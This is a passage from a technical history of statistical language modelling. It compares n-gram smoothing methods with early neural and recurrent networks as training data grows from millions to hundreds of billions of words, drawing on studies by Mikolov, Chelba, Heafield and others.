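But the quoted comparison, like Banko and Brill's comparison of 10 million words with 1 million, changes both the model and the amount of data. In practice, researchers often had to choose between a simple model trained on more text and an elaborate one trained on less, because the elaborate model could be too slow to train on all the available text. Such a comparison does not show how the elaborate model would perform if it had the same text. For language models, this was bound to become a practical question, because a neural network can learn from the same unlabelled text as a table of counts,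 and computing time was the only obstacle.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira also suggested that for many tasks, a billion or so examples come close to covering every case that matters. If that were true of word sequences, a more complex model could add little to a large enough table of n-gram counts. The n-gram models of the next few years give a way to check this.

### A smoothing method that gained ground

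The advantage of better smoothing does not always shrink with more training data. Botha (2014), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages*, used a Bayesian n-gram model, the hierarchical Pitman-Yor model, as a starting point for predicting compound words. The Pitman-Yor model's lead over Kneser-Ney smoothing widened as the training text grew from 100,000 to 60 million tokens.

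Because both methods smooth n-gram counts, the lead should eventually disappear, but it grew over this 600-fold range. One possible reason is that more text also brings in many new sequences with low counts. Languages that form words freely produce especially many rare items. In Botha's example, German can extend "Regenschirm" (umbrella) to "Regenschirmhersteller" (umbrella manufacturer) and then to the manufacturers' trade union, all in one word. Goodman had seen something similar in English when Kneser-Ney smoothing became more valuable in a model that included 5-grams. The lead may therefore still be growing at the largest data size tested, even if it must eventually disappear.

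### Kneser-Ney smoothing on almost a trillion tokens

Much of Stupid Backoff's appeal was that it took less computation than Kneser-Ney smoothing, but Kneser-Ney models soon became easier to compute. In 2013, Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues showed in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* how to compute one by repeatedly sorting the n-grams on disk, so that one machine could handle far more text than would fit in its memory. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (2014), Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen applied the method to a public collection of web pages.

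| Model | Training text (tokens) | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney, Brants and colleagues | 31 billion | 400 | 2 days |
| Stupid Backoff, Brants and colleagues | 1.8 trillion | 1,500 | 1 day |
| Kneser-Ney, Heafield and colleagues | 126 billion | 1 | 2.8 days |
| Kneser-Ney, Buck and colleagues | 535 billion | 1 | 8.2 days |

Some of the improvement comes from newer hardware, but outsiders could now do what had recently required a data centre. Google had released n-gram counts from a trillion tokens in 2006, but had left out every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times. Kneser-Ney smoothing needs those rare sequences to set its discounts, so outsiders also needed their own counts.

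Heafield and colleagues added their model of 126 billion tokens to a strong translation system that already used 7 billion tokens of English. The BLEU score rose by 0.8 for each of three source languages, from 27.4 to 28.2 for Czech, from 32.6 to 33.4 for French and from 31.8 to 32.6 for Spanish. The added model used 18 times as much text, so the gain was about 0.2 points per doubling. In the 2013 contest, which ranked systems by human judgement, the enlarged system beat all others, including Google's. This shows that a university group could catch up, but not which smoothing method is better on large data, since the competing systems differed in many other ways.

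Buck and colleagues went further and trained a Kneser-Ney model on 975 billion tokens of English. The model took up 5.6 terabytes. Before counting, they removed duplicate lines, which made up about 80% of the English text. The line "Add to" alone had occurred 1.4 billion times.

On a test set of English news, the model had a perplexity of 58.6, compared with 93.8 for a mixture of models trained on much smaller but generally cleaner collections. The difference is 0.68 bits per word, nearly as much as the 0.76 bits that Goodman gained on the largest training set by combining six techniques. This result supports Goodman's remark about the value of simply using more text.

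In French the result was the opposite. The web model, trained on 49 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 65.8, while the mixture of smaller collections reached 62.0. The cleaner text, much of it news like the test set, helped more than the larger quantity. The amount of training text therefore can't always explain which model does better, because some text is more useful than other text.

Buck and colleagues also added their models to translation systems for five language pairs and gained between 0.5 and 1.4 BLEU points. Only the Hindi-to-English system translated into English, and it gained 0.9 points. The other four needed models of languages for which the web supplied far less text, such as German (52 billion tokens) and Czech (6 billion).

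For translation into Spanish, they measured how the gain depended on the amount of web text. They used test sets from two years:

| Web text added | Gain in BLEU, 2012 test | Gain in BLEU, 2013 test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million lines | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 200 million | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 800 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.9 | 1.1 |

On the 2013 test, the first 50 million lines produced more than half of the total gain, and increasing the data 26-fold added only another half point. Scores rose more steeply on the 2012 test, but Buck and colleagues could not rule out that some test sentences were in the web text. The older test set had more time to spread online, so copied sentences may account for part of the difference.

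The sizes of the two English models also help test the idea that a large corpus eventually covers most cases. The table below lists how many distinct sequences each model contained.

| Length of sequence | Distinct sequences in 126 billion tokens | Distinct sequences in 975 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.4 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 2 words | 3.8 billion | 15.3 billion |
| 3 words | 17.6 billion | 61.9 billion |
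| 4 words | 39.9 billion | 156.8 billion |
| 5 words | 59.8 billion | 263.7 billion |

The larger corpus had 7.7 times as many tokens and 4.4 times as many distinct five-word sequences, each of which occurred fewer than four times on average. The two corpora came from different web crawls, and many of the 2.6 billion "words" must be misspellings, names and junk from web pages. Still, the number of distinct sequences showed no sign of levelling off near a trillion tokens. A table of five-word sequences was far from complete, and a table of longer sequences would have been even less complete.

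Heafield wrote in 2013 that some newer neural language models had given better results than n-gram models, although the practical use of these neural models still depended on n-gram models.

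## Early neural models and Mikolov's test of the belief, 2000 to 2012

Until about 2010, neural language models were rarely trained on more than 30 million words of text. Nearly all the evidence in their favour therefore came from small training sets, where Goodman had found that clusters and caches also helped most. Mikolov, then a doctoral student in Brno, tested whether a neural model's advantage would also shrink as the training text grew. He found that the advantage increased, but only if the network grew too.

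### The feedforward model and its cost

Bengio and colleagues presented word vectors as an answer to the curse of dimensionality, the problem that so many word sequences are possible that most long ones in a new text never appeared in the training text. A good model therefore has to move probability from the sentences it was trained on to similar ones.

Their network was feedforward, meaning that information flows in one direction, from the context to the prediction. It computes a probability in four steps:

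1. It looks up the vectors of the previous n−1 words and joins them into one long vector x.
2. Each unit of a "hidden layer" takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1.
3. An output layer combines the hidden units into a score for every word in the vocabulary.
4. The network exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities.

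In symbols:

y = b + W x + U tanh(d + H x)

P(next word = i) = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Here H, U and W are learned weights, and b and d are learned constants. W connects the vectors directly to the output, and some versions leave it out.

Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network on 14 million words of Associated Press news, using a vocabulary of 17,964 words and five words of context. The network had about 12 million parameters, whereas a vocabulary of that size allows about 3 × 10²⁵ six-word sequences.

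Such networks were slow because the last step includes a sum over the whole vocabulary. The network has to score every word to find the probability of one, whereas an n-gram model looks up a few stored numbers. In the Associated Press network, the output layer accounted for 99.7% of the calculations. Five passes through the text took three weeks on 40 processors.

Mikolov gives the general formula for a feedforward network:

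training time ∝ passes × training words × (context words × vector size × hidden units + hidden units × vocabulary)

With four words of context, vectors of 100 numbers, 300 hidden units and a vocabulary of 50,000, the first term in the bracket is 120,000 and the second is 15 million. The network repeats this computation for every word, usually over ten or more passes through the text, while counting n-grams takes one pass and very little work per word. According to Mikolov, most neural models for speech recognition in 2012 were still trained on only 5 to 30 million words.

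Bengio and colleagues found a smaller neural lead on the larger of their two corpora, but this may not support claim (a), because the network for that corpus may have been too small and only partly trained. On 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, their best network, mixed with a trigram model, was 0.31 bits per word ahead of the best n-gram model they tried (a perplexity of 252 against 312). On the larger Associated Press corpus, the lead was only 0.10 bits (109 against 117). The Associated Press network had 60 hidden units, compared with 100 for the Brown network, and was trained for only five passes through the text, while the Brown networks had needed 10 to 20.

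### Sampling from 600 million words

Schwenk and Gauvain (2005), in *Training Neural Network Language Models On Very Large Corpora*, asked whether neural models would still help when n-gram models had several hundred million words to train on. They were building a speech recogniser for French broadcast news and had about 600 million words of text: 508 million from newspapers, 88.5 million from commercial transcripts, and 4 million from detailed broadcast transcripts, which were the most relevant.

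Two changes reduced the computation. The network predicted only the 8,192 most frequent words, and a 4-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing predicted the rest. In each pass, the network trained on all the detailed transcripts and on new random samples of 10% of the commercial transcripts and 1% of the newspapers. A pass took 12 hours, whereas training on all the newspapers once would have taken more than 12 days.

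| Text available to the network | Perplexity, network alone | Perplexity, mixed with 4-gram | Word error rate of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (4-gram model only) | – | 70.2 | 14.24% |
| 4 million words | 103.0 | 67.6 | 14.02% |
| 22 million | 97.5 | 67.9 | 13.88% |
| 92.5 million | 84.0 | 66.7 | 13.81% |
| 600 million | 80.0 | 66.5 | 13.75% |

The 4-gram model in the mixture always had all 600 million words, so most of the table compares models with different amounts of text. Two comparisons are more equal. With only the 4 million words of detailed transcripts, the network alone was 0.06 bits better than a Kneser-Ney model trained on the same text, but with all the available text it was 0.19 bits worse.

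This looks like an extreme form of claim (a), in which the better model loses its lead altogether, but the hidden layer had 500 units in both cases. The network also was not trained on much of the newspaper text. Each pass sampled 1% of it, so 50 passes, about where the published training curves end, could cover at most half. Mikolov later wrote that networks trained with this kind of simple sampling perform much worse than those trained on all the data.

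Adding the network to the 4-gram model still helped. Its contribution to the mixture rose from 0.05 to 0.08 bits as its training data grew, and the final mixture cut the word error rate of a carefully tuned system by half a percentage point.

### A recurrent network

In 2010, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues complained in *Recurrent neural network based language model* that models from research often worked well only with "very limited amounts of training data". People who built real systems relied on what the paper called the popular belief that more data is all we need. Mikolov and colleagues criticized the researchers as much as the belief, because most of the researchers' techniques improved only slightly on simple baselines.

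The paper proposed a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and feeds its hidden layer back into itself:

s(t) = f(U w(t) + W s(t−1))

y(t) = g(V s(t))

Here w(t) is the current word, s(t) is the hidden layer after reading it, and y(t) is the list of probabilities for the next word. U, V and W are learned weights, f maps each value to between 0 and 1, and g is the same exponentiate-and-divide step as before. Each hidden layer depends on the previous one, so s(t) can in principle carry information from any earlier word. A feedforward network has to learn separately what "sky" implies two words back and four words back, whereas a recurrent network can keep "sky" in its hidden layer wherever it occurred.

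In practice, these early networks had a short memory because the error signal used in training fades quickly as it passes back through earlier steps. Mikolov found that adding a cache helped a recurrent network about as much as it helped a feedforward one, and concluded that the recurrent network's advantage came from better use of nearby words.

The 2010 paper also includes a small test of data size. Mikolov and colleagues mixed a recurrent network with a 5-gram Kneser-Ney model. The mixture beat the 5-gram model alone by 0.31 bits with 200,000 words of training data, 0.35 bits with 1 million and 0.50 bits with 6.4 million. The network's hidden layer had 90 units for the two smaller sets and 250 for the largest.

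Another test in the paper reverses the usual comparison between a simple model with a lot of text and an elaborate one with little. The task was to transcribe meetings:

| Model | Training text | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, Kneser-Ney smoothing | 5.4 million words of meetings and phone calls | 25.7% |
| 4-gram | more than 1.3 billion words from many sources | 24.5% |
| Recurrent network | 5.4 million words of meetings and phone calls | 24.2% |

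Replacing the n-gram counts with a neural network reduced errors slightly more than giving the n-gram model about 240 times as much text. The extra text was probably less relevant to meetings, so the same amount of well-matched text would have reduced errors more.

### The test on 223,000 to 37 million words

A fuller test first appeared in the 2011 paper *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, by Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues. Mikolov's 2012 thesis repeats the results and presents them as a test of his expectation that a richer model's lead would grow with the amount of training text.

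The training text came from the *New York Times*, in five portions of increasing size. The baseline was again a 5-gram model with modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, and the test material was *Wall Street Journal* sentences read aloud. To measure word error rate, the models chose among a recogniser's 100 best guesses for each sentence. The bits column below is calculated from the two perplexities.

| Training words | Perplexity, Kneser-Ney | Perplexity, with network added | Gain in bits | Gain as share of loss | Word error rate, Kneser-Ney | Word error rate, with network added |
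|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 223,000 | 415 | 333 | 0.32 | 3.7% | – | – |
| 675,000 | 390 | 298 | 0.39 | 4.5% | 15.6% | 13.9% |
| 2.2 million | 331 | 251 | 0.40 | 4.8% | 14.9% | 12.9% |
| 6.4 million | 283 | 200 | 0.50 | 6.1% | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| 37 million | 212 | 133 | 0.67 | 8.7% | 12.2% | 10.2% |

The gain more than doubled in bits, so the trend did not come from reporting it as a share of the loss. If the gain had stayed at 0.32 bits, its share would have risen only from 3.7% to 4.1%. The gain grew by an average of 0.16 bits for every tenfold increase in text, whereas the gain from Goodman's full combination had fallen by about 0.07 bits. The mixture trained on 6.4 million words also had a lower perplexity than the 5-gram model trained on 37 million, so adding the network lowered perplexity more than training on nearly six times as much text did.

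The word error rates are less clear. Mikolov reported that the relative reduction in errors rose from 10.9% to 16.4%, but in percentage points the reductions were 1.7, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.0. Most of the rise in the relative figure comes from the baseline's falling error rate. The test set had only 333 sentences, and Mikolov warns in the thesis that error rates on small test sets can vary by half a point. The advantage in recognition clearly persisted, but these figures do not establish that it grew.

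### How far the result goes

The figures with the network are for a mixture of the network and the n-gram model, so they overstate the network's own lead. In the 2010 experiments on 6.4 million words, a network with 250 hidden units was 0.35 bits ahead of the 5-gram model when used alone and 0.50 bits ahead when mixed with it. At 37 million words, adding the n-gram model to the network lowered the word error rate only from 10.3% to 10.2%.

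On the smallest training sets, the mixture's results could hide a neural network that was worse than the n-gram model on its own. Mikolov chose the mixture weights on the same 333 sentences, and nearly all the weight could go to the better model, so the mixture could hardly do worse than the n-gram model. A network that was worse than the 5-gram model after training on 223,000 words could still have improved the mixture. The table therefore can't rule out claim (b). This matters less for claim (a), because a network that was worse at first would have improved relative to the n-gram model even more than the table suggests.

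The baseline had no cache, which was one of Goodman's complaints about such comparisons. The missing cache probably made little difference, since adding one to the baseline on the smaller Penn Treebank corpus only reduced the network's gain from 5.8% to 5.3% of the loss.

A more serious problem is that the test stopped at 37 million words, about an eighth of Goodman's largest set. As with Botha's comparison of smoothing methods, a gain that is still growing at the largest size tested may shrink later. Mikolov's test refuted the generalisation that people had drawn from Goodman's measurements, that the advantage of any better model shrinks with more data. It did not contradict the measurements themselves, in which the gains from 5-grams and sentence mixtures had also grown.

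### Why the network has to grow

Mikolov enlarged the network's hidden layer as the training text grew, tuning its size for each portion and using up to 800 units. An n-gram model grows automatically, because more text contains more distinct word sequences and each one adds an entry to its table. A network keeps the same number of parameters until someone enlarges it, so fixing its size would let only the n-gram model grow.

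In the thesis, Mikolov also trained networks with 20 and 80 hidden units on increasing amounts of broadcast news text, up to 400 million words, and mixed each with an n-gram model. This time the gain from adding the network shrank as the text grew. In a talk at Google in April 2012, he said the improvements from a network of fixed size seemed "to vanish with more data", as people had said of Goodman's techniques.

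The two kinds of error explain the difference. A small hidden layer can represent only a limited number of patterns, so its approximation error is high. This matters little when the training text is short, because the n-gram estimates are so poor that even rough generalisation between similar words helps. With more text, the small network soon gets close to the best it can do, while the n-gram model continues to improve. Mikolov added that a small network has to use many of its parameters to model common short patterns. On a large corpus the n-gram model already predicts those well, so the network adds less.

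Results from the same type of network can therefore appear to support either side. Someone who chose a network's size on a small corpus and kept it fixed while adding text would have found what claim (a) predicts. This probably partly explains the weak results on Associated Press news and French broadcasts.

Enlarging the network made training even slower. Mikolov and colleagues had pointed out in 2010 that training time increases faster than the amount of text, because more text brings a larger vocabulary and requires a larger hidden layer. For anyone limited to a fixed amount of computation, a very large n-gram model could still be the better choice, even if a large enough network would have performed better on the same text.

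### Broadcast news with 400 million words

In 2011, Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues moved to about ten times as much text in *Strategies for Training Large Scale Neural Network Language Models*. They used a state-of-the-art IBM recogniser for English broadcast news, whose 4-gram Kneser-Ney model was trained on about 400 million words.

The vocabulary of more than 80,000 words was divided into 400 classes by frequency to make training practical. The network first predicted the class of the next word and then the word within that class, so it had to compute far fewer scores for each prediction. Mikolov put the speedup at more than a hundredfold on large data sets, with perplexity 5 to 10% higher.

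They also sorted the text by relevance. They cut it into 560 chunks, trained a bigram model on each and measured how well each model predicted a sample of broadcast news. They discarded the worst chunks and trained the network on the remaining 318 million words, in order from least to most relevant.

| Hidden units | Perplexity, network alone | Perplexity, mixed with 4-gram | Gain over 4-gram, in bits | Word error rate of mixture |
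|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (4-gram model only) | – | 140 | – | 13.11% |
| 40 | 228 | 134 | 0.06 | 12.90% |
| 80 | 183 | 127 | 0.14 | 12.70% |
| 160 | 160 | 122 | 0.20 | 12.58% |
| 320 | 138 | 113 | 0.31 | 12.31% |
| 640 | 116 | 102 | 0.46 | 12.00% |

On the same text, the gain ranged from almost nothing to nearly half a bit, depending only on the size of the network. The gain had not levelled off at 640 units, so even the largest network was probably too small for this much text. A network on its own needed about 320 units to match the 4-gram model. The best system combined three large networks with the 4-gram model and had a word error rate of 11.70%, a relative reduction of nearly 11%.

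These results don't extend the rising trend of the earlier test. The largest gain here was 0.46 bits, less than the 0.67 bits on 37 million words. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the test texts and baselines differ. The networks were no larger than the biggest ones in the earlier test, although the text was about ten times as long. Some of the gain came from selecting and sorting the text, which improved an 80-unit network by 0.16 bits over reading all the text in random order. An n-gram model gains little from this, because its counts don't depend on the order of the text and removing the worst chunks barely changed its perplexity. The experiment is good evidence that a neural model still helps at 400 million words, but not that its lead keeps growing.

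The thesis illustrates the n-gram model's remaining weakness with an example from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order to argue that statistics cannot distinguish a grammatical new sentence from an ungrammatical one. The 4-gram model, trained on broadcast news text, had no entry for any of the word pairs in either sentence, so it relied almost entirely on the frequencies of single words. It rated the grammatical version only about three times as probable as the reversed one, while the network with 640 units rated it about 37,000 times as probable.

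### Leaving the short patterns to n-grams

The networks with the most hidden units took weeks to train. Mikolov and colleagues got similar results faster by training a small recurrent network jointly with a maximum-entropy model, which assigns each n-gram a learned weight instead of a count. These weights connect the last few words to the output without going through the hidden layer. There are too many possible n-grams to store a weight for each, so a hash function assigns them to positions in a fixed-size array, and some n-grams share a weight.

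Each step uses only the weights for the current context. With n-grams of two and three words, the extra computation was about the same as for adding two hidden units. The drawback was memory use, since an array of a billion weights took up 8 gigabytes.

In the joint model, the n-gram weights handle common short patterns, so the hidden layer can learn what they miss. Adding these weights to a network with 80 hidden units cut its perplexity from 183 to 123. A joint model with only 40 hidden units had nearly the same word error rate as an ordinary network with 320 (12.37% against 12.31%, each mixed with the 4-gram model), and it trained in a few days instead of many weeks. Mikolov got much worse results when he trained the two parts separately and mixed their predictions.

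The joint model reduced but did not remove the need for a larger hidden layer. With the text in random order and a hidden layer of fixed size, the joint model's advantage over the n-gram model shrank as the text grew, though more slowly than an ordinary recurrent network's did.

Mikolov also trained a joint model with 480 hidden units on 37 million words of news, used it to generate 15 billion words, and built a 5-gram model from the generated text. He wanted a fast substitute for the network, but the experiment also tests how much an n-gram model can gain from extra text. If the network's lead came mainly from the n-gram model having too few counts, the 5-gram model should have come close to the network, since it was built from 400 times as much text as the network was trained on, all generated by the network itself.

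| Model | Perplexity on held-out news |
|---|---|
| 5-gram, trained on the original 37 million words | 80 |
| 5-gram, trained on 15 billion generated words | 80 |
| Mixture of the two 5-gram models | 75 |
| The network that generated the text | 59 |

The new 5-gram model was trained on 400 times as much text as the original one but was no better, and it remained 0.44 bits behind the network. Mixing the two 5-gram models closed only about a fifth of that gap. Part of the remaining gap must still be estimation error, because even 15 billion words leave out many possible five-word sequences.

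Mikolov expected that, with billions of words of training data, neural networks would need to be trained jointly with some kind of n-gram model, because ordinary recurrent networks with thousands of hidden units seemed intractable to train.

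## Tests on a billion words and more, 2013 to 2016

Mikolov had measured the growing gap between neural and n-gram models on at most 37 million words, when engineers were already counting n-grams in hundreds of billions of words. In 2013, by then at Google, he helped release a much larger public test. Over the next three years, some groups reported that neural models were far ahead of n-gram models on corpora of this size, while others found them roughly level or behind. The results differed mostly because some groups trained their networks for longer than others, and some combined them with an n-gram model.

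### The One Billion Word Benchmark

For *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013), Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues started with 2.9 billion words of English from a translation contest and removed duplicate sentences, which left about 0.8 billion words. The vocabulary was the 793,471 words that occurred at least three times. They set aside 1% of the sentences and used a fiftieth of those, about 160,000 words, as the test text.

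The test design, if anything, favours n-gram models, because the sentences are in random order. A model can't use anything before the start of the current sentence, which makes a cache useless and removes part of a recurrent network's advantage. Shuffling also means that many test sentences probably come from the same articles as training sentences, which should help a model that relies on repeated phrases.

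| Model | Perplexity | Gain over Kneser-Ney, in bits | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stupid Backoff 5-gram | 87.9 | −0.38 | 0.4 hours on 200 processors |
| Katz 5-gram | 79.9 | −0.24 | 2 hours on 100 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 67.6 | – | 3 hours on 100 |
| Recurrent, 256 hidden units | 58.3 | 0.21 | 60 hours on 24 |
| Recurrent, 512 hidden units | 54.5 | 0.31 | 120 hours on 24 |
| Recurrent, 1,024 hidden units | 51.3 | 0.40 | 240 hours on 24 |
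| Mixture | 43.8 | 0.63 | – |

Stupid Backoff has a perplexity here because Chelba and colleagues rescaled its scores to add up to one. At 0.8 billion words it was still 0.38 bits behind Kneser-Ney smoothing, so the two methods did not predict text equally well at this size, even though Brants and colleagues had found a narrowing gap in translation quality. Katz smoothing was 0.24 bits behind Kneser-Ney, much more than the 0.05 bits in Goodman's trigram models, because 5-grams depend more on good smoothing.

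In the mixture, the largest recurrent model had a weight of 0.61 and the middle one 0.13. Stupid Backoff had 0.20 and Kneser-Ney only 0.06, which surprised Chelba and colleagues. Together, the two n-gram models still had about a quarter of the weight in the best system.

The recurrent models in the table also used n-grams. Each followed Mikolov's joint design, which combines a recurrent network with a maximum-entropy model that looks up to nine words back. The perplexity of 51.3 therefore does not measure how well a recurrent network performs alone.

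The first networks tested on the benchmark without such help did no better than the 5-gram. *BlackOut* (Ji, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2015) lists five earlier recurrent models with perplexities from 68.8 to 72.5, each trained for about 60 hours on 32 machines. The best was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. The paper's own network, with 2,048 hidden units, reached 68.3 after about a week of training on one machine.

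Such networks did much better when mixed with a Kneser-Ney 5-gram. A network with 2,048 units and a smaller vocabulary reached a perplexity of 43.9 in the mixture, and one with 4,096 units reached 42.0. In 2015, recurrent networks alone had not beaten the 5-gram on this corpus, but adding one could cut the 5-gram's perplexity by more than a third.

The strongest rival to the recurrent hybrid was also based on counts. Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba (2014), in *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation*, combined n-grams with skip-grams, which are contexts with some words left out. Goodman had also tested skip-grams. Some of those in the 2014 model had gaps of up to ten words. The model looks up how often each word followed each context, adjusts these frequencies with learned weights and adds them up.

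It reached a perplexity of 52.9, only 0.04 bits behind the hybrid, and took a tenth of the time to train. Longer n-grams alone would not have achieved this, since going from 5-grams to 8-grams lowered Kneser-Ney's perplexity only from 67.6 to 62.9. Most of the hybrid's lead over the usual baseline therefore did not require a neural network. But mixing the two models gave a perplexity of 41.3, 0.31 bits better than the hybrid alone, so each had learned a good deal that the other had not.

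### Eight billion words and an extrapolation

Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, asked how the performance of each kind of model changed as data and model size grew. They worked at a speech-recognition company and had collected about 8 billion words of broadcast transcripts, Wikipedia and web news. They tested on transcripts of TED talks so that none of the test text could appear in the training data.

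Their 5-gram model of the full corpus took up 362 gigabytes as a text file and 69 gigabytes in a compact format. Even the compact version was too large for commercial speech recognisers. They also trained 5-grams on random portions of the corpus and extrapolated the curve of perplexity against corpus size. They estimated that beyond a trillion words, each tenfold increase in text would cut perplexity by less than 6%, or 0.09 bits. The extrapolated curve levelled off at a perplexity of about 73.

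A recurrent network with 8,192 hidden units, trained on the billion words that best matched the talks, reached a perplexity of 57.5. This was 48% lower than the 5-gram's perplexity, a lead of 0.94 bits, and the network had about half as many parameters. Its perplexity was also well below the 5-gram's limit of 73. Selecting the most relevant text had improved the 5-gram by another 15%, but the same improvement would lower that limit only to about 62. Williams and colleagues concluded that even a 5-gram with unlimited data was unlikely to beat a recurrent network.

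This is a more direct test of claim (a) than Mikolov's, because it compares the network with the 5-gram's estimated limit instead of its current performance. The estimate is the weak point, because the longest curve ended at 8 billion words, less than a hundredth of a trillion, and the value of 73 depends on the type of curve fitted.

The test text matters too, because adding news and encyclopedia articles to the training data may do little to help a model predict spoken talks. On better-matched text, n-gram models were still improving quickly with larger training sets. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the perplexity of a Kneser-Ney 5-gram trained and tested on Google's news corpus fell 32%, from 67.1 with 13 billion words to 45.3 with 130 billion. This range stops short of a trillion words, so the slowdown could still come later. Even so, the figures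 that Williams and colleagues called "a hard limit" are better read as a rough estimate for one test.

With 2,048 hidden units, the network gained little from more text beyond about 4 billion words, and Williams and colleagues suggested enlarging it, as Mikolov had done. The largest networks cut word error rates on two speech recognisers by an average of 18% relative to using the n-gram model alone.

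### One week of training

Chen, Grangier and Auli (2015), in *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models*, reached less favourable conclusions about neural models. They trained feedforward networks that read the previous ten words. Each network trained for one week, or one day for the small Penn Treebank corpus, on a single graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once. They tried seven ways of handling the computationally demanding output layer, and the table gives the best result for each corpus.

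| Corpus | Training words | Vocabulary | Perplexity, Kneser-Ney 5-gram | Perplexity, best network alone | Network's lead in bits | Perplexity, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 1 million | 10,000 | 141.2 | 121.1 | 0.22 | 107.0 |
| Gigaword (news) | 4.6 billion | 100,000 | 57.1 | 52.0 | 0.13 | 42.0 |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 0.8 billion | 793,000 | 70.2 | 85.2 | −0.28 | 55.6 |

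The networks did worst on the corpus with the largest vocabulary, not the one with the most text, because a larger vocabulary slows the output layer. On the benchmark, a standard network processed only 156 million words in its week of training, about a fifth of the corpus.

On Gigaword, Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of text. The standard network improved very little beyond 500 million words, while the Kneser-Ney model used all 4.6 billion. By then the network was only slightly ahead, with a perplexity of 56.5 against 57.1, so its lead must have been larger on less text. That lead nearly vanished as the data grew, as claim (a) predicts.

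Most of the networks were still improving when the week ended, and the researchers wrote that "training time, not training data, is the main factor limiting performance".

They also found that Kneser-Ney predicted rare words better, contrary to a common belief about neural models. On the rarest 30,000 words of the Gigaword vocabulary, six of the seven networks did worse than the 5-gram. The seventh, which predicted word classes first, as Mikolov's networks for broadcast news did, beat the 5-gram on all words outside the 20,000 most frequent.

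On the benchmark, this design processed about 25 times as many words per second as the standard network. Chen and colleagues attributed its success with rare words to its speed, which let it train on each of them several times in a week. This suggests that the other networks did poorly on rare words largely because they had not trained for long enough.

### Better perplexity, worse translations

In *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation*, Baltescu and Blunsom (2014) trained a neural model and a Kneser-Ney model on the same 2 billion words of English. Both used four words of context. The neural model had a slightly lower perplexity (115 against 120), but when each was the only language model in a French-to-English system, the neural model's translations were worse, with a BLEU score of 31.55 against 33.01. Using both models together raised the score to 33.87. Translations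 into Czech and German were also better with the n-gram model than with the neural model.

A language model's perplexity can improve without its translations improving. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities the model gives to text that people wrote, but good translation also requires it to give low scores to bad candidates. Speed was also a problem, because translating one sentence takes several hundred thousand scores. It took 1.6 seconds per sentence with the n-gram model and 42 seconds with the neural model that gave the best translations.

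The neural model's main advantage was that it needed only about 0.4 gigabytes of memory, while the n-gram model needed 12. Baltescu and Blunsom also shrank the n-gram models by training them on less text. Among models smaller than 1 gigabyte, the neural ones scored more than one BLEU point higher. Without a memory limit, the n-gram model beat even their largest networks by more than half a point, and they expected only modest gains from enlarging the networks further.

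This is good evidence about the systems of 2014, but the neural model had no more context than the n-gram model. Its only advantage was sharing information between similar words, which helps less with 2 billion words of training text. When Williams and colleagues used a recurrent network, which has no such limit on context, to choose among an English-to-Russian system's candidate translations, the BLEU score rose from 32.3 to 33.5.

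### Equal data and equal computing time

If a network stops training early, its parameters are not yet the best that its training text would support. The resulting loss, usually called optimisation error, adds to approximation and estimation error, and it shrinks with computing time rather than with data. A Kneser-Ney model has almost none, because it is finished after counting the text once and more computing would not improve it. On Gigaword, this took eight hours on an ordinary processor.

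Training two models on the same text until each stops improving shows how much each can learn from that text. Claim (a) is about this comparison. Limiting the computing time instead shows which model is the better choice within that limit. Both comparisons are useful, but the result of the second can change whenever hardware or software improves, even if the models and data stay the same.

The flat curve beyond 500 million words in the one-week test therefore mainly reflects the limit on training time, though it is easily mistaken for a limit on what the network could represent. The result was a sound guide for anyone with one GPU and one week in 2015, but it was weak evidence about whether more data favours n-gram models.

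Faster methods soon changed the advice as well. Grave, Joulin and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs*, kept the most frequent words in a short list and moved the rest into groups with smaller vectors, which the network uses only when needed. Their LSTM reached a perplexity of 43.9 on the benchmark in less than three days on one GPU. In the earlier study, which Grangier also worked on, the best network was still 0.28 bits behind Kneser-Ney after a week. The new one was about 0.6 bits ahead of the original baseline in less than half the time. The improvement came partly from the faster output layer, but the new network was also recurrent and ran on a newer GPU model.

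Comparisons on equal data can also mislead if the network is too small for the text. Google researchers reported two such cases in 2017, one on search queries in the talk *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) and one on news in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*.

| Training text | Perplexity, Kneser-Ney | Perplexity, ordinary recurrent network | Perplexity, network with 65,536 "experts" |
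|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion words of queries | 114.5 | 111.1 | – |
| 100 billion words of queries | 87.9 | 101.0 | – |
| 10 billion words of news | 67.1 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| 100 billion words of news | 45.3 | 47.0 | 28.9 |

The ordinary networks did better than the n-gram models on 10 billion words but worse on 100 billion. Both networks stayed the same size as the data grew, like the small networks in Mikolov's thesis. For queries, the n-gram model grew from 4.1 billion to 24.5 billion parameters, while the network stayed at 4.1 billion. The Kneser-Ney models for news were also trained on 30% more text than is listed in the table, which helped them slightly.

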